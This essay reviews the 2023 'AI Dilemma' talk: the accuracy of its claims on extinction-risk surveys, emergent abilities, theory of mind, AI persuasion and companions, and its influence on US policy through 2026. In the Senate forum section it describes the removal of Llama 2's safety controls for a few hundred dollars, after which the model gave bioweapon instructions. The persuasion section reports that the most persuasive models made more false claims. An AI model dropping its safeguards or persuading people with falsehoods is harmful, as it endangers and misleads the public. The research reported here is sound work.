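Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by explaining that few people answered each question because the survey assigned questions at random, and that hardly anyone skipped the ones they saw. This is a good answer to the complaint about numbers, because with 162 randomly chosen respondents the sampling error on "half" is only about 8 percentage points either way. The 83 per cent who never replied are a bigger problem, since nobody knows what they think. Grace's best evidence on this comes from the 2023 edition. Among its 2,778 respondents,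 those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else. Worried researchers are therefore unlikely to have produced the result by answering more often.

Other questions gave similar results. In 2022, 48 per cent of respondents put at least a 10 per cent chance on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least that chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Harris was roughly right about the answers but wrong to present them as the belief of half the field. The plane comparison is worse, because aircraft engineers have test results and crash records to work from, while AI researchers were guessing about machines that didn't exist. Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates.

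For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in summer 2024 to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. The team argues that asking for probabilities of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. But the two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation. The team's survey also has a non-response problem, with 4,260 usable answers from almost 100,000 invitations.

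Newer surveys cover different questions. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The 2023 survey remains the usual reference for extinction risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 language models with those of 1,321 researchers who took that survey.

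### Sudden abilities

Raskin said that as models grow, they repeatedly fail at arithmetic until, "boom", they can do it, and that nobody can predict when. Jason Wei, Yi Tay, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had described this pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and plotted dozens of tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then rose steeply. Harris quoted Google's Jeff Dean as saying there were few compelling explanations for this. The quotation comes from the same paper, which Dean co-wrote.

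A month and a half after the talk, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90 per cent, it will score 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump from almost zero. Many of the jumps disappeared under measures that gave partial credit.

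This didn't settle the matter. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng, Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Users also often care about the strict score, since a program that is 90 per cent correct may not run. Raskin was right that developers can be surprised by what a model can do, but wrong to suggest that the jumps were a complete mystery.

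His account of theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes, has held up less well. He said that GPT models had reached the strategic level of a seven-year-old by January 2022 and almost that of a nine-year-old by November. These ages came from a preprint that the psychologist Michal Kosinski released in February 2023, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Kosinski had not tested strategy, but whether models could follow stories about people with false beliefs, such as someone who trusts a wrong label on a closed bag.

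Tomer Ullman responded within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). When he made the bag transparent, the model still answered as if the person looking at it believed the label. Kosinski then added stricter controls. In the version he published in 2024, the November 2022 model solved only 20 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about the level of a six-year-old. So the "nine-year-old" claim was wrong about the models of the time.

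The talk was right about the direction, though. In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat the human average on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did worse at recognising a faux pas. Good scores on such tests don't show that a model will use the skill to manipulate anyone.

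Harris also said that chatbots had silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry, making dangerous knowledge available to the public. The models had learned chemistry from text written by people, and laboratory work takes more than knowing facts. The warning was premature, but developers later took it seriously. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make weapons of mass destruction.

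The speakers did better on the pace of progress. Raskin pointed out that forecasters in 2021 had expected AI to take four years to solve about half of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it took one. He expected near-perfect scores by the end of 2023, which was about a year too early. By July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

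### Elections and persuasion

Raskin said that "2024 will be the last human election". He meant that after that, the side with more computing power would win, by testing synthetic messages on the whole population and using bots to build relationships with voters over years.

Reviews of the 2024 elections found little sign of this. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed a result. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Raskin's prediction was about the elections after 2024, so the American presidential election of 2028 will be a fairer test. But it is a very strong prediction, and nothing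 in the 2024 record suggests that computing power was about to decide elections.

Experiments give the claim more support. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek, Benjamin Lewis and colleagues had voters discuss candidates with a chatbot. During the 2024 American campaign, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a video advertisement. Some effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

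Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and colleagues ran larger experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with nearly 77,000 British participants and 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual, which Raskin had stressed, added very little. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

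Raskin had also imagined "AlphaPersuade", a system that would practise persuasion against itself until it was better than any known human. He said this was already possible in 2023. Philipp Schoenegger, Francesco Salvi, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues tested part of the idea in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at persuading quiz-takers to choose both right and wrong answers than people who were paid a bonus for success. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that AI can outdo the best salespeople or politicians. All these experiments also paid people for their attention, while a real campaign has to persuade voters to talk to its bot. AI persuasion is real and growing, but it has turned out to be much weaker than the talk implied.

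Raskin was also too early in calling 2023 the year "all content-based verification breaks". He argued that three seconds of audio were enough to copy a voice, but banks and families still rely on voices and faces. The fraud he described did become serious, though. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

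### The race to intimacy

Harris and Raskin predicted that chatbot companies would race for intimacy as social media companies had raced for attention, and that the bot with the "primary intimate relationship" in a person's life would win. Raskin showed a conversation he had had with Snapchat's new chatbot while posing as a 13-year-old. The chatbot responded warmly to plans for a trip with a much older adult and missed obvious signs of grooming.

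This prediction has held up better than most of the talk's claims. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The same year, Elon Musk's company xAI added flirtatious animated companions to its chatbot Grok, while Character.AI, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

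But intimacy is still a small part of what most people do with chatbots. The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12 per cent of American teenagers had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, while more than half had used one for schoolwork. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David Deming and colleagues, classified a large sample of messages and found that only 1.9 per cent were about relationships or personal reflection. Companies have so far competed at least as hard to be useful at work and school as they have for intimacy.

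The harm is also less certain than the trend. Cathy Mengying Fang, Auren Liu, Valdemar Danry and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Those who used a chatbot most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. However, participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

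## How far the talk reached, from 2023 to 2026

### The audience

Before they recorded the talk, Harris and Raskin presented their slides in private to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Your Undivided Attention*. The version of 9 March 2023 developed from these briefings.

Later that month the news anchor Lester Holt interviewed them for NBC's evening news, which had roughly seven million viewers a night. Harris told Holt that the release of ChatGPT had started a "race to recklessness". He thought asking one company to pause was unrealistic, and wanted companies to reach an agreement like the treaty that ended nuclear tests above ground. NBC described the AI Impacts survey more accurately than the talk had. It reported that nearly half of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome,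 such as extinction, at least a 10 per cent chance. On 24 March, the day CHT released the talk as a podcast, the *New York Times* published an essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Harris and Raskin that opened with the same comparison to a dangerous plane.

The video had more than 1.6 million YouTube views by the time the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) released a follow-up episode on myths about AI that spring. By March 2026, CHT put the total at 3.6 million. If both figures count the same thing, nearly half the views came in the first weeks. This is a large audience for an hour-long slide presentation, but *The Social Dilemma* reached about ten times as many households in its first month. Harris and Raskin also gave the talk at conferences, including the Aspen Ideas Festival (*The A.I. Dilemma*, 2023).

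CHT says the talk brought "the AI race" into mainstream conversation. The idea is older than the talk. *Time* ran a cover story on the AI arms race in February 2023, and Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of such a race in 2013. CHT also presents the talk as proof of its ability "to see around corners", but Harris said on the podcast Technically Optimistic that the impact of large language models "snuck up on me by surprise".

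### Senator Murphy's tweet

The clearest case of a politician using the talk is an embarrassing tweet by the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. On Sunday 26 March, two days after the podcast came out, he wrote that nobody had programmed ChatGPT to learn advanced chemistry, but that it "decided to teach itself" and then made the knowledge available to anyone who asked. An unnamed source told The Daily Beast that Murphy got this from Harris and Raskin's presentation. The timing fits, and the tweet's wording closely follows Harris's claim about chemistry in the talk.

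AI researchers objected at once. Melanie Mitchell replied that every sentence of Murphy's description was wrong. Mitchell (2023) explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that ChatGPT builds a statistical model of its training text, which included plenty of chemistry, and contains no agent that decides to learn anything. Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand and wasn't talking about AI destroying humanity. He accused his critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology". Mitchell found this strange because she and many of the other critics wanted stricter transparency rules for AI companies.

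Mitchell was right about the word "decided" and about where the chemistry came from. But Murphy had a point too, because nobody had written rules of chemistry into the model, and its developers had to test it to find out how much it knew. Language models' later success in mathematics showed that The Daily Beast had overcorrected when it compared ChatGPT to a phone's predictive text and said it couldn't really teach itself anything.

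Murphy had picked up a vivid and misleading example. His tweet didn't mention competition between companies, which was the main subject of the talk, or the generator functions that Raskin had mentioned on stage. Murphy did later write about a race, saying in a June 2025 essay that AI companies were "in a race to deploy consumer-facing, job-killing AGI" (quoted in Perrigo, 2025, *TIME100 AI 2025*). By then so many people described the industry this way that he could have got the idea elsewhere.

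### The White House

On 20 June 2023 President Biden met a group of AI experts and advocates at a hotel in San Francisco. Fortune (2023) named Harris among them, along with Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and studies bias in facial recognition. Two days later Harris gave an interview to National Public Radio. In the transcript, KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), the host introduced him as someone who had warned for years about the threats from AI. Harris had spent most of those years on social media's harms, so the introduction shows how easily his reputation carried over to AI. He ended by urging listeners to call their members of Congress and ask for international regulation (Kelly and Ermyas, 2023).

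Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. This requirement had a similar aim to Harris and Raskin's demand that companies prove a system safe before releasing it, but was much weaker, because developers only had to report their results and didn't need permission to release.

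There is no documented link between the talk and the order. Fortune (2023) reported in October that Biden questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings while his staff prepared the order, and that his science advisers and Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. Harris was one of many people Biden heard from. By the time of the San Francisco meeting, the administration had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and brought in the heads of four leading AI companies, according to the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023). CHT's own list of the talk's effects includes briefings for governors but not the order. Any influence the talk had on federal policy would have been short-lived, since the Trump administration rescinded the order, as the law firm Paul Hastings noted.

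### The Senate forum

Harris's involvement with Congress is better documented. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of a series of closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. Your Undivided Attention lists Harris and Raskin as invited speakers, along with Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. More than two-thirds of senators attended. When Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, all of the more than 20 guests raised their hands, according to a *Washington Post* report in the Press Herald.

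Harris used the forum to attack Meta's policy of releasing its models for anyone to download. He said that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish soon showed in *BadLlama* (2023) that they could remove the controls from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200, so Harris was right that the safeguards were flimsy. But to show that the release was dangerous, he needed more than an alarming answer from the model. He also needed evidence that it gave a would-be attacker more help than a search engine.

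Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, tried to shift the discussion from Harris's worry about what would happen if AI worked to the risk that it would work worse than its sellers promised. She said that a model's good score on a medical school entrance test did not make it fit for medical use, and that errors fall hardest on people who are poorly represented in the data.

Schumer told reporters that he came out of the meeting "exhilarated" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that senators couldn't ask questions in the morning session. The Senate AI Working Group reported that more than 150 experts took part in the forums. It produced a policy roadmap in May 2024 but no comprehensive law. Harris's invitation is weak evidence for the talk's influence, because he had testified to Congress three times before he turned to AI,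 and Schumer might well have invited him anyway.

### The other events of 2023

The talk came during the busiest few months the AI debate had yet had.

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Harris and Raskin give the talk |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute dates its open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
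| 24 March | CHT releases the talk as a podcast |
| 29 March | *Time* publishes an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calling for a complete shutdown |
| 1 May | The *New York Times* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has left Google and is warning about AI |
| 16 May | Sam Altman asks a Senate committee to regulate AI |
| 30 May | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |

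These events were connected. Harris and Raskin signed the pause letter, and each new warning gave journalists a reason to quote the earlier ones. GPT-4 probably accounts for much of the rest, because it made the warnings easier to believe and would have done so even if the talk had never taken place. Hinton changed his mind for his own reasons. He said he had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because of what he had seen Google's models do.

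To measure the talk's separate effect, a researcher would need a group of similar people, or a similar country, that went through the same spring without it. No such group exists, because anyone could watch the video, and the people who chose to watch were probably more interested in AI than others from the start.

Polls show that opinion changed that year. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

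| Survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |

The rise of 14 percentage points between December 2022 and August 2023 equals about 36 million American adults. It is far too large to be a sampling error, and it lasted. Even if each of the first 1.6 million views came from a different American adult, and the talk turned every one of them from excited to concerned, that would account for only 0.6 of the 14 points. The talk could have had a large effect on public opinion only indirectly, through journalists and politicians who passed its message on.

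Fear of extinction was also common before the talk. In a Monmouth University poll of 805 Americans in January and February 2023, 55 per cent were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44 per cent in 2015. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 people in May, 61 per cent said AI could threaten civilisation. The two polls' questions were too different for the higher figure in May to be evidence that fear had risen.

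Unlike most others warning about AI that spring, Harris and Raskin were already known to politicians and editors from *The Social Dilemma*, and they could present AI as a repeat of a problem their audience believed it understood. Nobody had to accept a theory of superintelligence first. This probably helped them reach people who would have ignored Yudkowsky, so the talk may have helped bring the concerns of AI safety researchers to the mainstream. Hinton and the pause letter also did this, and probably had a larger effect.

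### Distraction, panic and hype

Raji's disagreement with Harris at the Senate forum raises the common objection that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. They then asked how worried participants were about various risks.

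The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simple idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about Congress, where time is limited and an hour spent on biological weapons can't be spent on faulty medical software. The participants also read only a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, while the critics are concerned about years of coverage.

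A second group of critics says such warnings are a form of advertising. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel called this "criti-hype". A company makes an inflated claim about its product, and a critic repeats the claim as a danger instead of a benefit, so readers still come away with an inflated idea of the product. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that enthusiasts and doomsayers share the false assumption that AI is a single, autonomous force. Bender told The Daily Beast in 2023 that companies such as OpenAI would rather have policymakers worry about sentient machines than regulate how the companies collect data.

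Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, accuses the people who spread the warnings of profiting from them. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), she called this "panic-as-a-business" and argued that frightening predictions attract media attention, which brings their makers influence and money.

Vinsel's description fits parts of the talk. The chemistry claim exaggerated what chatbots did on their own, and Harris's account of social media credited the platforms with more power over opinion than experiments have found. But identifying criti-hype doesn't settle whether a warning is true, since a product can be both oversold and dangerous. Tobacco companies would have gained nothing from critics who said that cigarettes were strong, and warnings about AI haven't obviously helped sales either, because the public grew more concerned about AI as the warnings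 spread.

The charge of serving the companies fits CHT least well. Altman and other chief executives signed the extinction statement at no cost to themselves, but CHT asks for legal liability, which could be expensive for them. It also advised the lawyers of Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI in 2024 after her teenage son's suicide. Weiss-Blatt's criticism of incentives is stronger. CHT's income depends on donors who think the danger is serious, including the Future of Life Institute, so it has a reason to pick the most alarming version of a claim. But AI companies have an even stronger financial reason to play the danger down.

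On Technically Optimistic, Harris said that people call him a fearmonger, a doomsayer and a pessimist, and he argued that the speed of the race left companies no way to make safe decisions. He gave his fullest reply in 2026, in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. He said he wanted to create "clarity that will create agency", meaning that people can act together if everyone sees the danger and knows that everyone else sees it too. He also said that believing a bad outcome is inevitable helps to bring it about. Raskin added that people who see it as extremely hard to avoid, but not inevitable, still have something to do. This answers the charge of spreading despair but not the charge of exaggeration, because people who share a false picture of the danger can also act together.

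### From a talk to a campaign

By 2026 the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) had moved from warning people to organising them. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary featuring Harris and Raskin, opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Daniel Roher, one of its directors, began work on it when he was about to become a father. He told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and struggled to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life. The film also includes interviews with heads of AI companies and people who are excited about the technology. CHT directs viewers who wonder what to do next to two of its projects, a policy report called the AI Roadmap and a campaign called the Human Movement.

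The Human Movement is very broad. Harris's examples of it include turning a phone's screen grey, defacing an advertisement for an AI product, and national bans on social media for children. Raskin counts smiling at a baby on a plane. Its more definite political demand is that supporters press candidates in the 2026 midterm elections to take positions on AI issues, from data centres to jobs. Harris also proposed laws with memorable names taken from films. A "No HAL 9000" law would keep AI systems out of sensitive infrastructure unless someone could verify that they were controllable. Because the movement includes almost any resistance to screens, it can claim almost any success as its own, and many of the laws that Harris listed had other campaigners behind them.

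The allies listed beside the film are just as varied, including the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, the children's group Fairplay, the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies and a Buddhist group. Harris's media appearances have the same range. In September 2026 he spoke to Fox News Radio after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with human lives. According to Fox News Radio's *A Race To Recklessness?* (2026), the Trump administration was questioning the timing of such warnings so close to the midterms. Less than three weeks later Harris was on Democracy Now!, a left-wing programme. The Fox episode's title repeats a phrase he had used with Lester Holt three and a half years earlier.

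### What the Roadmap keeps of the scene's vocabulary

CHT released an episode about the Roadmap on 2 April 2026, according to Center for Humane Technology's *All episodes*. The report sets out seven principles:

1. Companies should build AI safely and transparently.
2. AI companies owe the public a duty of care.
3. AI design should centre on human well-being.
4. AI should not automate away meaningful work and human dignity.
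5. Innovation should not come at the expense of rights and freedom.
6. Countries should agree on limits to AI.
7. Society should balance the power that AI gives.

For each principle, CHT proposes changes to norms, laws and product design. Pete Furlong, a policy analyst there, said these reinforce one another because new norms raise demand for laws, laws push companies towards safer designs, and safer products change what people expect.

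The Center for Humane Technology's web summary, *The AI Roadmap*, uses none of the sensemaking scene's special terms, including "metacrisis", "generator function", "third attractor" and "epistemic commons". It also omits the center's own term "wisdom gap". Several of the ideas remain in plainer language.

| Term | Nearest equivalent in the Roadmap or its launch episode |
|---|---|
| Rivalrous dynamics | Companies and countries that reason "if we don't build it, someone else will" |
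| Subsuming of our substrate | An industry that extracts value from people's data, work and private thoughts |
| Wisdom gap | A future in which "wisdom and responsibility" match the power of AI |
| Epistemic commons | A gap between what companies know about AI and what the public knows |
| Third attractor | A "better future", with responsibility matching power at every level of society |

The first and last rows are the closest matches. The others are loose, and critics of technology companies who have no connection to the scene also write about extraction and secrecy. In the launch episode, Harris used a technical term that Schmachtenberger often uses, "multipolar traps", for situations in which each side acts badly because it expects to lose otherwise. But the rationalist writer Scott Alexander had made the term popular in 2014, so Harris could have picked it up elsewhere.

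The choice between chaos and oppression, which shaped Harris's 2025 TED talk, has also become less prominent. According to the seventh principle, the main problem is concentrated power, which is growing even as open models spread the technology. The style has moved even further from that of the sensemaking scene, whose members like to combine opposing views. In the launch episode, Raskin asked, "Are you pro human? Are you pro machine?" and added, "It's very simple."
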